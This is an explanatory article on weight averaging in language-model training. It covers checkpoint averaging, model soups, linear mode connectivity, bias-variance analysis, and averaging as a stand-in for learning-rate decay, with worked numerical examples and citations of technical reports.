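# Checkpoint averaging and model soups in the training of frontier language models

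## What weight averaging is and where it enters training

Weight averaging combines copies of a neural network that training has left in different states into one network. Each weight, or learned number, in the new network is the mean of the corresponding weights in the copies. The new network is the same size as each copy and takes the same amount of compute to run. Developers of large language models average weights at several points in training, so the model people use may have weights that no training run produced.

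### Weights, checkpoints and stages

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. At each step, a program called the optimizer measures the loss, which is how badly the model predicts a batch of text. It then changes every weight slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the change. Because each batch is only a sample of the data, part of every step is noise.

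A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) documents a language model with openly released weights. Near the end of pre-training, the checkpoints that went into the released model were 25 steps apart, or about 1.6 billion tokens at about 64 million tokens a step. Developers usually save the optimizer's running records too, because training cannot resume cleanly without them, but these records can be left out of the average. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), for instance, reports averaging only the weights.

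Training runs through several stages, and each leaves copies behind that a developer might average.

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model is trained to predict the next token. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), an open model from NVIDIA, was pre-trained on 25 trillion tokens. Many developers then add mid-training, a late phase of pre-training on selected data, often with a falling learning rate. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks.

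The remaining stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has judged one better; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. Developers can also use such pairs to train a separate reward model, which scores answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model, here called the policy, writes answers, the reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the policy drifts from where it began. Developers skip, repeat and reorder these stages as they see fit.

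### Three ways to take the mean

Write $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ for the weights of $K$ copies of a model. The plain average is

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i .$$

The formula applies to each weight in the network separately. If a weight has the values 2, 4 and 9 in three copies, its value in the averaged model is (2 + 4 + 9) / 3 = 5. Real weights are mostly small fractions, but the arithmetic is the same.

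A weighted average gives the copies unequal shares $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$\bar\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\theta_i .$$

With shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same three values give 0.4 + 1.2 + 4.5 = 6.1. The result is now closer to the newest copy's value because that copy has the largest share.

An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a running value $m$ and updates it each time a new copy arrives:

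$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t .$$

Here $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old average kept at each update. Suppose a weight has the values 2, 4 and 9 in three successive copies of the model, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The average starts at 2, moves to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, and then to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6. From oldest to newest, the copies' shares of the final average are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Strict halving would give the oldest copy 0.125, but its share is larger because the average started from it. This difference fades over a long run. In real training $\beta$ is usually close to 1. At 0.999, with an update at every step, a copy's share halves about every 693 steps.

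An EMA that runs alongside training stores only one extra set of weights, but the developer has to fix $\beta$ in advance. Saving checkpoints takes up disk space but lets the developer decide how to average them afterwards. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), a study of training models to handle longer texts, combines the two approaches by computing an EMA afterwards from the saved checkpoints of one run.

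Nobody has settled which averaging formula is best, even for the simplest case of checkpoints from a single run. *Extra-Merge* (2026), a study of averaging during pre-training, takes the latest $n$ checkpoints, spaced $\tau$ steps apart, and compares a plain average with two EMA settings. The plain average had the lowest and steadiest loss on held-out text. The A.X K2 team used the same kind of window, with $n$ = 6 and $\tau$ = 25, but chose a weighted average that favours the most recent checkpoints because it judged that the latest one had converged best.

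### An averaged model against an ensemble

The prediction ensemble is an older way to combine models. The developer keeps several models separate, runs all of them on every input and averages their outputs. Readers can easily confuse this with averaging weights, but the two methods can give quite different answers.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and multiplies its input by both. One copy has $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 3, and the other has $a$ = 3 and $b$ = 1. Each copy triples its input, so an ensemble that averages their outputs also triples it. The averaged model has $a$ = $b$ = 2 and quadruples it. If the copies instead have weights of 1.9 and 2.1 in one and 2.1 and 1.9 in the other, each multiplies its input by 3.99, and the averaged model still multiplies it by 4. In this toy model, averaging weights closely approximates averaging outputs when the copies' weights are close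 together, but not when they are far apart.

An averaged model is an attractive stand-in for an ensemble because it takes less memory and computing to run. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes of memory. An ensemble of five such models fills 1,000 gigabytes and does five times the computing for every token. The average of the five fills 200 gigabytes and does the computing of one. Song and Zheng (2026), in their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define merging by this contrast: the merged model takes no more resources to run than any one of the models that went into it.

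The averaging step also takes few resources. The A.X K2 team averaged the model piece by piece, so it never had to hold the whole model in memory. The team included the router, the component that decides which of the model's specialised sub-networks handles each token, in the average after finding that this helped. Checkpoints from a single run require no extra training, but five fine-tuned models require five fine-tuning runs, whether they are ensembled or averaged. An ensemble also preserves the disagreement among its members, which averaging discards. When five models give five different answers, that is a sign of uncertainty that a single averaged model cannot provide.

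### Where developers average

Developers average at five places in the pipeline.

| Place | Copies that go in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Along one run | Checkpoints from different moments of the same run | A base model with less of the noise of the last few steps |
| Across fine-tuning runs | Models fine-tuned separately from the same starting weights | One fine-tuned model, known as a model soup |
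| Across reward models | Reward models from separate training runs | One scorer for reinforcement learning |
| Across reinforcement-learning policies | Policies from separate runs, or from different moments of one | One policy, to release or to train further |
| Across specialists | Copies of a base model trained for different domains, such as code | One general model |

In three well-known cases, Meta averaged weights after fine-tuning for Llama 3, Google averaged them in reinforcement learning for its Gemma models, and Cohere averaged them to combine specialist models for Command A.

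The literature uses "merging" inconsistently, which can mislead. Song and Zheng use "model merging" for any combination of several models' weights into one set, which is also its meaning here. *Extra-Merge* and *Nemotron 3 Super* use "merging" for averages of checkpoints from a single run. Results for checkpoints from one run need not hold for separately trained models, or vice versa, and *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* gives a reason. Checkpoints from one run share a history. The later copy contains all the changes of the earlier one and a few more, so the differences between them are strongly correlated. Specialist models have changed in different directions, and each has a skill that the others lack. The study tried DARE and TIES, two methods designed for combining separately trained models, on 25 checkpoints of one run, and simple averaging did better.

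### From Polyak and Ruppert to model soups

The idea predates deep learning. The statistician David Ruppert in 1988 and the mathematician Boris Polyak around 1990 independently proposed averaging the successive estimates, or iterates, of a procedure that searches for an optimum by noisy steps. The last iterate keeps jittering around the optimum, but the jitter goes in all directions, so averaging cancels much of it. For well-behaved problems with a single optimum, theory shows that the average approaches the optimum about as fast as any method can, even with steps that would leave the last iterate too noisy.

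A neural network's loss has many low points, and the average of two of them might have a high loss. Izmailov and colleagues nonetheless made averaging work in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), under the name stochastic weight averaging. They kept the learning rate fairly high late in training, either constant or cycling up and down, so that the optimizer kept moving around a region of good solutions. They collected weights at intervals and took the plain average, which improved performance on new data with almost no computation beyond ordinary training. They also noted that the individual sets of weights need not be good solutions themselves, so the method differs from picking the best checkpoint.

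In 2022, Model soups extended weight averaging from one training run to several. Common practice was to fine-tune many models with different settings and keep only the one with the best validation score; a soup instead averages the weights of the models. This works far better when all the models start from the same pre-trained weights, which Song and Zheng call the most important condition for merging language models. Meanwhile, averaging checkpoints from a single run was also applied to language model pre-training. *QAM* (2026), a paper on merging checkpoints, credits this to 2023 work by Sanyal and colleagues, who averaged early in training and at high learning rates.

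### What developers disclose

Most public knowledge about averaging in released models comes from technical reports by developers who publish their weights. These reports describe the procedure well but often give little evidence of its effect. The A.X K2 report covers averaging in one paragraph, with enough detail for someone else to follow the recipe. It specifies six checkpoints, their spacing, the weighting, and the treatment of the router. It then states that the merged model is consistently stronger than any single checkpoint in the window, but it gives no scores, so how much averaging helped, and on which tasks, is unknown.

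Some teams do compare merged models with unmerged checkpoints. NVIDIA did so throughout the Nemotron 3 Super run, and the base model it chose for post-training was a merge. At each point, though, NVIDIA reports the best of three merges against a single unmerged checkpoint, which favors merging. For the German-English model, the developers tried plain averages and several other mixtures of late checkpoints, and compared them with the checkpoint they would otherwise have released. No merge was consistently better, and they concluded that merging was not a decisive source of extra capability. Negative results like this one are valuable because developers who try averaging and see no benefit have little reason to write it up.

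Much less information is available about the leading closed models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations with the same underlying weights, has a section on training data and process. It covers data sources, the web crawler, filtering, and "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" after pre-training, but does not mention averaging. Anthropic says that it takes snapshots of the model during training and that the evaluations use the final ones unless it specifies otherwise, but a final snapshot could be either the last checkpoint of one run or an average of several. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic does not seem to have disclosed more about training for the newer Claude 5.2 models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a close reading of their system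 card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences in the training summary.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about as brief. Its section on data and training describes diverse, filtered datasets and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, and it does not mention averaging either. The card's safety overview does mention checkpoints, as files that OpenAI encrypts.

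This omission is not evidence for or against the two companies using weight averaging. The same sections also leave out the learning rate and batch size, although training required both. System cards mainly report on safety and capabilities, and a developer has commercial reasons to leave out a useful training trick.

Google's public statements do not confirm that it averages the weights of its current closed Gemini models, though it describes averaging for its open Gemma models and could easily use the same methods. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, from August 2025, describes the pre-training data in broad terms, as a large and diverse collection across many domains. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness, reproduces an answer in which Google declines to give further details of its training data "for security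 reasons". Both documents concern data rather than how Google combines weights, and the model card describes a model older than Gemini 4.

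## Why averaged weights can work, and when they fail

Each layer of a neural network multiplies the previous layer's output by its own weights and then applies a non-linear function, so changing one weight alters the effect of many others. Averaging the weights of two good networks may therefore produce a useless one.

Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what remains by an outgoing weight. The network adds the two results. In network A, the first unit's weights are both 1 and the second unit's are both −1. Positive inputs pass through the first unit and negative inputs through the second, so the output always equals the input. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. Averaging A and B makes every weight 0, so the averaged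 network outputs 0 for every input.

Reordering hidden units doesn't change what a network computes if each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. Song and Zheng count $(n!)^L$ equivalent versions of a network with $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units, so one layer of ten units has about 3.6 million. Nothing makes two runs that start from different random weights arrive at the same ordering, so averaging them combines units with unrelated functions. Yet developers average separately trained models and often get a better one.

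### Linear mode connectivity

To find out whether two models will average well, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between them. A point on that line is $(1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1, and the plain average sits at $\alpha = ½$. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the mean loss of the two ends:

$$B = \max_{\alpha\in[0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1+\alpha\theta_2\big) - \tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big).$$

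*BUMP* (2026), a study of interpolation between networks, uses this definition and calls two networks linearly mode connected if the barrier is near zero. Song and Zheng instead subtract the loss of the worse network, so barrier heights from different papers are not always comparable. Earlier researchers had found curved paths of low loss between independently trained networks, but those paths don't show that averaging will work, because the average lies on the straight line between the networks.

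In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) established experimentally when the property holds. They made two copies of each of several randomly initialized image classifiers and trained both copies on the same data in different random orders. They then measured the error at 30 points along the line between the two sets of trained weights, and counted the pair as connected if the barrier stayed below 2%. Only the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, passed. For all the others, error on the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though the two copies had started from identical weights.

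The result changed when Frankle and colleagues trained one network for a while before copying it. ResNet-20, a small image network, needed only the first 3% of its training in common for the two copies to end up connected. ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, needed about 20%. Because copies that split later also spend less time training apart, the researchers repeated the test on two of the networks, giving the copies a full-length run after the split however late it came. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so the state of the network at the split mattered, rather than the time spent apart.

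Fine-tuned models share a far longer stretch of training, because all of pre-training comes before the split. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, compared pairs of image models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights with pairs trained from scratch on the same task. The fine-tuned pairs had no barrier, and some points between them performed slightly better than either model. The pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, even when both members began from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models were also closer together, with weights 178 units apart on clipart images, against 822 for the pair trained from scratch. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because on chest X-rays the distances were much more similar, at 200 and 255, and the pair trained from scratch still had a barrier.

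### What a shared start supplies

Song and Zheng argue that pre-training gives each hidden unit a function, which fine-tuning mostly preserves. Weights in the same position then serve roughly the same function in every copy, so the ordering problem doesn't arise.

If differences in the order of their units are what prevent independent networks from being averaged, matching the order should solve the problem, and to some extent it does. *BUMP* describes work by Ainsworth and colleagues (2023), who reordered one network's units to match another's and brought the barrier to zero, though such matching often needed very wide networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening alone steadily improves the merged network until it performs as well as the originals, without any reordering.

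Transformers, the design behind current language models, are harder to align because their attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) can also swap places, and whole sets of internal values can rotate or change scale, while the output stays the same. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, trained such transformations for both models at once to lower the loss on the line between them. The barrier on a text benchmark fell nearly to zero for language models with 160 million weights, but a small barrier remained with billions of weights. Independently pre-trained language models can therefore be averaged with an extra optimization step, but the simple mean of their raw weights is still likely to be useless. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes the same two usual routes to linear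 connectivity: a shared early stretch of training, or alignment afterwards.

A shared starting point does not guarantee that averaging will work either. Most of the early evidence came from images, but *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that language models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights could settle in any of a small number of separate low-loss regions, or basins. Models in the same basin tended to generalize to unfamiliar text in the same way. Trying to match units across basins returned the original ordering, which suggests that the models really had learned different strategies.

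### The gain in a bowl-shaped loss

Connectivity explains why the average need not be bad. Why it should be better than its ingredients takes a little algebra.

Suppose the models lie close enough together that the loss around them is quadratic, like a bowl. Write $d_i = \theta_i - \bar\theta$ for the deviation of model $i$ from the average, $g$ for the slope of the loss at the average, and $H$ for the curvature matrix, which records how quickly the slope changes in each direction. Then, exactly,

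$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_i) = \mathcal{L}(\bar\theta) + g^\top d_i + \tfrac12\, d_i^\top H d_i .$$

Now take the mean over all $K$ models. The deviations from an average always add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes:

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \mathcal{L}(\theta_i) = \mathcal{L}(\bar\theta) + \frac12\cdot\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K d_i^\top H d_i .$$

For a quadratic loss, the mean loss of the models equals the loss of the averaged model plus half the mean of $d^\top H d$, where $d$ is a model's displacement from the average and $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. If the loss surface is bowl-shaped, it has no negative curvature, so this last term is never negative and the averaged model's loss is no higher than the models' mean loss.

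Suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the loss ½(10$x$² + 0.1$y$²). This loss is steep in $x$ and shallow in $y$, and its minimum is at (0, 0).

| Model | Weights ($x$, $y$) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 4) | 5.8 |
| Second | (−1, 6) | 6.8 |
| Average | (0, 5) | 1.25 |

The two models have a mean loss of 6.3. Their deviations from the average are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and $d^\top H d$ is 10 + 0.1 = 10.1 for each. Half of that is 5.05, and adding the averaged model's loss of 1.25 gives 6.3, which agrees with the formula.

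Almost the whole gain comes from $x$, where the models were on opposite walls of a steep valley and averaging put the result in the middle. Averaging did not help in $y$, along the valley's shallow floor, where the average is 5 away from the lowest point, further than the first model was. Averaging cancels differences between the models but does not replace progress that none of them has made. A falling learning rate also damps swings between steep walls, and *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) suggests that averaging might act as a proxy for lowering the learning rate.

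The guarantee is relative to the models' mean loss, but a developer usually wants to beat the best model. To do that, the gain from averaging has to exceed the gap between the mean loss and the best loss. In the first example, the gain was 5.05 and the gap was 0.5. In the same bowl, the models (0, 1) and (2, 1) have losses of 0.05 and 20.05, with a mean of 10.05. Their average, (1, 1), has a loss of 5.05, which is about half the mean but about a hundred times the loss of the better model. The gain is 5 and the gap is 10. Averaging models of similar quality is therefore much safer than averaging good models with bad ones.

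The same pattern appears in benchmark scores, although they are not quadratic losses. *QAM* tested weighted averages of checkpoints from two public pre-training runs, with 3 billion and 9 billion weights. The merged models beat the mean score of their constituents in 105 of 108 comparisons across groups of tasks. Against the best constituent on each individual task, the results were nearly even, with 147 wins, 5 ties and 118 losses in 270 comparisons. This second test strongly favors the constituents, because the best one is picked after seeing the scores, which fluctuate considerably between checkpoints. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for 72 fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The plain average of all 72 scored 79.97% on ImageNet, just under the best single copy at 80.38%. Averaging only the models that helped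 on held-out data raised the score to 81.03%.

Real loss surfaces can have ridges between basins, where the surface curves downward on either side. There the curvature term can turn negative, and the averaged model then has a higher loss than the mean loss of its ingredients. Song and Zheng show that for two models, if the curvature never exceeds $M$ in size, this excess is at most $\tfrac{M}{8}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$. In a bowl, the gain from averaging two models has a similar form, $\tfrac{1}{8}(\theta_1-\theta_2)^\top H(\theta_1-\theta_2)$. Doubling the distance between the models therefore quadruples both the potential gain and the potential harm.

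### Likeness to an ensemble

Comparing the averaged model with a prediction ensemble also helps explain the benefit, since ensembles have long been known to reduce error. In the earlier toy model with two multiplied weights, moving the copies ten times closer to their average made the gap between the averaged model and the ensemble a hundred times smaller.

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) proves in general that a weight-averaged model matches the ensemble of the original models to first order. A small change in the weights changes a model's output by an amount proportional to the change, plus a remainder of the order of its square. When the models' outputs are averaged, the proportional parts cancel because the models' deviations from the averaged weights add up to zero. The averaged model and the ensemble therefore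 differ only by the squared remainder.

Either a soup of two models or their ensemble can have the lower loss. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for the difference, which has two parts. The first favours the soup when the loss curves upward along the line between the models. The second always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the models give similar outputs or the soup makes confident predictions. The approximation matched the measured differences closely once they excluded the models trained at the highest learning rate, which had moved too far from their starting weights for it to hold.

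### Bias, variance, covariance and distance

The similarity between weight averaging and ensembling is useful because statisticians know exactly how an ensemble affects error. Suppose the whole training process were repeated many times with different random choices, and each resulting model were asked the same question. Bias is the gap between the right answer and the mean prediction. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around that mean. Covariance measures how much two models' predictions deviate from the mean in the same direction.

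The variance of a mean of $K$ predictions contains $K$ variance terms and $K(K-1)$ covariance terms, all divided by $K^2$. For squared error, Ramé and colleagues therefore write the expected error of an averaged model as

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac1K\,\text{variance} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{covariance} + O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The last term is the extra error from averaging weights instead of outputs. $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance between the average and the model furthest from it, and the $O$ means that the extra error grows at most in proportion to $\bar\Delta^2$ as long as the distances are small.

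Suppose the variance is 1 and a developer averages ten models. If the models tend to make the same errors, with a covariance of 0.9, the variance and covariance terms add up to 0.1 + 0.81 = 0.91, so averaging removes less than a tenth of the variance. With a covariance of 0.3, they add up to 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37. More models would not help much in either case, because the sum cannot fall below the covariance. If the models are identical, the covariance equals the variance and averaging changes nothing.

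Weight averaging removes errors peculiar to single runs, but not bias that the runs share. If every run learns the same wrong rule, the averaged model does too. Ramé and colleagues show that weight averaging fails on ColoredMNIST, a set of digit images in which colour predicts the label during training and the relation reverses in the test. The case for averaging reward models, discussed later, uses the same distinction between individual and shared errors.

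### Different, but not too different

Averaging works better when the models make different mistakes (the covariance term) and worse when their weights are far apart (the distance term). It is hard to get the first without the second, because training choices that change a model's mistakes usually move its weights as well.

Ramé and colleagues tested the trade-off on pictures of household objects, training on three visual styles and testing on a fourth. They compared averages of up to 60 checkpoints from one good run with averages of up to 60 models from separate runs. The two performed equally well at first and both improved as the number grew, but the averages of separate runs gradually became better. They had this advantage only when the runs shared a starting point and differed moderately in settings such as the learning rate. With extreme settings, or with final layers that started from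 different random weights, the average could do worse than the individual models in it.

Averaging separate runs gave only a modest gain over averaging along a single run. On DomainBed, a benchmark of five image collections that tests models on unfamiliar kinds of picture, ordinary training scored 65.6%. Averaging along a single run raised this to 67.1%, averaging 20 separate runs gave 67.6%, and averaging 60 gave 68.0%. A developer who can do only one run therefore still gets most of the improvement.

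Wortsman and colleagues found the same trade-off by measuring the angle between the directions from the pre-trained weights to each of two fine-tuned models. The wider the angle, the more the averaged model tended to improve on the pair's mean accuracy. Varying the learning rate, the random seed or the treatment of the training images widened the angle. At low learning rates, the soup and the ensemble had similar accuracy, but neither matched the best available. Both did well at moderate rates. At high rates, however, the ensemble was more accurate than the soup, and some pairs of models had a barrier between them.

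### The flat-minimum explanation

Another reason often given for the success of weight averaging is that the average lies in a flatter part of the loss surface, and flat solutions work better on new data. The idea comes from *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, where Izmailov and colleagues argued that the surfaces of training loss and test error have similar shapes but are slightly shifted from each other. A solution on the edge of a wide basin may fall outside it when the surface shifts, while one near the centre stays inside. They found that ordinary training tends to stop near the edge and that averaging moves the weights inward. The averaged network had a slightly higher training loss than the ordinary one but clearly better test accuracy. They could also move its weights further in random directions before its error rose by a given amount.

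These observations are good and fit the picture of an edge and a centre, but it is much less clear whether flatness is the cause. Dinh and colleagues argued in 2017 that no known definition of sharpness could explain generalization on its own, an objection that Izmailov and colleagues mention themselves. Part of the difficulty is that sharpness depends on how one writes the network down. In the toy model that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, the weights (2, 2) and (20, 0.2) both multiply the input by 4, so the two versions behave identically on every input. Adding 0.1 to $b$ makes the first version multiply by 4.2 and the second by 6, so the second looks far sharper.

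Ramé and colleagues put the explanation to a direct test with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that seeks out flat regions. If flatness were what made averaging work, SAM should work about as well. On the household objects it found solutions about as flat as averaging did, but with lower accuracy on the unfamiliar style. Combining the two gave the flattest solutions of all and no further gain in accuracy. They also cite DomainBed results from earlier work by Cha and colleagues:

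| Training method | Without averaging | With averaging along the run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 66.9% |
| SAM | 64.5% | 65.5% |

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) helped a single model but hurt the averaged one. Ramé and colleagues' explanation is that checkpoints from a SAM run make more similar mistakes, so averaging cancels fewer of them.

This evidence is strong against flatness as a full explanation, but it covers image models facing unfamiliar data. Ramé and colleagues note that on familiar data other researchers did gain by combining SAM with averaging. The quadratic example also counts against flatness as a full explanation. Its curvature is the same everywhere, so the average is exactly as flat as its ingredients, yet its loss still falls from a mean of 6.3 to 1.25. The gain therefore does not require a flatter point. Real loss surfaces are more complicated. *Entropic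 Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment of splitting one run into two and found that curvature varied along the line between the copies even where the loss barely did. The most defensible claim for flatness is that a wide basin lets models differ more before a barrier appears between them.

### Conditions for failure

The clearest reason to expect averaging to fail is that the networks started from different initializations. Without alignment, the average of two networks trained from separate random weights is usually no better than guessing, even if both networks are good. Newly added layers that start from different values can cause trouble even when they are a small part of the network, as the final layers did in Ramé and colleagues' experiment. Developers who add new layers before fine-tuning should therefore give them the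 same starting values in every run.

Models can also drift too far apart from a common start. The size of the training steps matters more than their number. Once the network had settled, Frankle and colleagues' copies stayed connected through a full-length run. Wortsman and colleagues report that models fine-tuned at their highest learning rate ended up far from the pre-trained weights, and that their selection procedure often rejected them. Checkpoints from a single run can also drift apart. In Neyshabur and colleagues' chest X-ray models, trained from scratch, a small barrier separated the best checkpoint from the final one, after the model had begun to overfit. Specialist models diverge on purpose, so developers have to decide how long to train them separately.

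Averaging can also fail when models are trained for conflicting objectives, even without a loss barrier between them. Suppose a model has one weight, $x$, and the loss is ½($x$ − 1)² on task A and ½($x$ + 1)² on task B. A specialist for A has $x$ = 1, with a loss of 0 on A and 2 on B. A specialist for B has $x$ = −1 and the reverse losses. Averaging their weights gives $x$ = 0, with a loss of 0.5 on both tasks. On each task, this is better than the specialists' mean loss of 1, as the quadratic result implies, but worse than the loss of the specialist trained for that task. Whether the average counts as a success depends on whether the developer wanted one general model or the best score on each task.

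Models trained with different objectives can still average well. Ramé and colleagues averaged models trained on the same classification task with three different objectives and scored 69.1% on the unfamiliar style, against 67.7% with ordinary training alone. Merging models made for unrelated purposes helps much less. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four open language models with 3 to 8 billion weights, collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each, and merged subsets of them with six methods, which did not include plain averaging. Only the simplest method, which adds the models' task vectors (fine-tuned weights minus starting weights) to the base model, reliably beat both the base and every fine-tuned version in the merge, and the gain was generally under 1% across sixteen benchmarks. The study is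 better evidence that mixed collections merge poorly than of why they do, because benchmark scores can't show whether the versions had conflicting aims or had moved too far apart.

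## Averaging checkpoints within pre-training and mid-training

Averaging checkpoints from one run usually works well, but it is less clear whether it has any benefit that lowering the learning rate does not. Most developers already lower the learning rate at the end of pre-training, and the two methods provide much the same gain.

In the usual schedule, the learning rate climbs during a short warmup, stays at its peak for most of the run, and falls during a final decay, also called annealing. Developers tend to save their best data for the decay. They have to choose when it starts and how long it lasts, and to train for longer afterward, they have to return to the last checkpoint before it began. By averaging checkpoints instead of decaying the learning rate, they could keep the rate constant and make a finished model whenever they need one.

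### How many checkpoints, and how far apart

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, tested the main choices in checkpoint averaging on Ling-mini, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Ant Group. The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses 1.4 billion of its 16.3 billion weights for any one token. WSM stands for Warmup-Stable and Merge, because the team held the learning rate constant after warmup and averaged checkpoints instead of lowering it.

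The length of the training window that the averaged checkpoints covered mattered most. Longer windows gave better models, with diminishing returns. The team fixed the window at 80 billion tokens and found that the number of checkpoints within it mattered less.

| Checkpoints averaged | Tokens between them | Mean benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | – | 60.33 |
| 2 | 40 billion | 62.77 |
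| 4 | 20 billion | 63.36 |
| 8 | 10 billion | 63.78 |
| 16 | 5 billion | 63.63 |

Averaging just two checkpoints gave about 70% of the largest gain. Going from 8 to 16 doubled the storage and did not help.

The steep valley in the earlier two-weight example suggests why the spacing between checkpoints matters. *Extra-Merge* assumes that the optimizer bounces between the walls of such a valley while drifting slowly along the floor. The paper tests this assumption on GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million weights, by measuring the loss along the line between neighbouring checkpoints. The loss was clearly lower at the midpoint than at either end, as expected if the two checkpoints sat on opposite walls. Between neighbouring averages, the loss fell all the way from the older to the newer.

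If the checkpoints are far enough apart that their bounces between the valley walls are unrelated, the average's expected squared distance from the valley floor shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/$N$, where $N$ is the number of checkpoints. Checkpoints saved a few steps apart may sit on the same wall, so averaging them cancels little of the bouncing. But a very long window includes old checkpoints from further up the valley, which pull the average back towards an earlier point in training.

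### Why an average can stand in for decay

Suppose a run has reached the weights $\theta_0$ and then makes three updates, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, with a checkpoint after each. An update here means the whole change between two saved checkpoints, however many steps it took. The four checkpoints are

$$\theta_0,\quad \theta_0+u_1,\quad \theta_0+u_1+u_2,\quad \theta_0+u_1+u_2+u_3 .$$

The first update appears in three of the four, the second in two and the third in one. Their plain average is therefore

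$$\bar\theta = \theta_0 + \tfrac34 u_1 + \tfrac12 u_2 + \tfrac14 u_3 .$$

A run that made the same three updates with the learning rate at 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 of its peak would end at exactly these weights. A plain average therefore works like a linear decay of the learning rate.

Other weightings imitate other curves. If checkpoint $j$ has the share $c_j$ of the average, update $i$ keeps the fraction

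$$w_i = c_i + c_{i+1} + \dots + c_k ,$$

because every checkpoint from $i$ onwards contains it. Tian and colleagues also run the formula backwards. A developer picks the decay curve first, as a falling series of fractions $w_1, \dots, w_k$, and then gives the newest checkpoint the share $w_k$, each earlier one the share $w_j - w_{j+1}$, and the oldest one whatever remains, $1 - w_1$.

The formula helps explain why exponential moving averages do poorly here. An EMA with $\beta$ = 0.5 gives four checkpoints weights of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, from oldest to newest. This scales the three updates between them by 7/8, 3/4 and 1/2, so half of the last update, including its noise, remains in the average. On Ling-mini, the best EMA scored 63.01 and the best plain average scored 63.95. Weights that imitate the 1 − √ curve, which falls steeply at first, scored 64.06, too close to the plain average to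 matter.

The equivalence holds only if the three updates are the same in both cases. In a real decay, a smaller first step leaves the model in a different place, so the next update is also different. Suppose a model has one weight $x$, a loss of ½$x^2$ and a learning rate at which each full step halves $x$. Starting from 8, the checkpoints are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and their average is 3.75. A run that takes its steps at 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 strength goes from 8 to 5, then 3.75, then 3.28.

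Both results are much further from the minimum at 0 than the last checkpoint, which is at 1. The example has no noise for averaging or decay to remove, so both only slow progress toward the minimum. Averaging helps late in training, when the benefit of reducing noise outweighs the lost progress.

### Averaging against an ordinary decay

To compare the two methods, Tian and colleagues started two training branches from a Ling-mini checkpoint trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. Both branches used 400 billion tokens of high-quality data. The team decayed the learning rate in one branch and kept it constant in the other, where they saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens and averaged the most recent ones.

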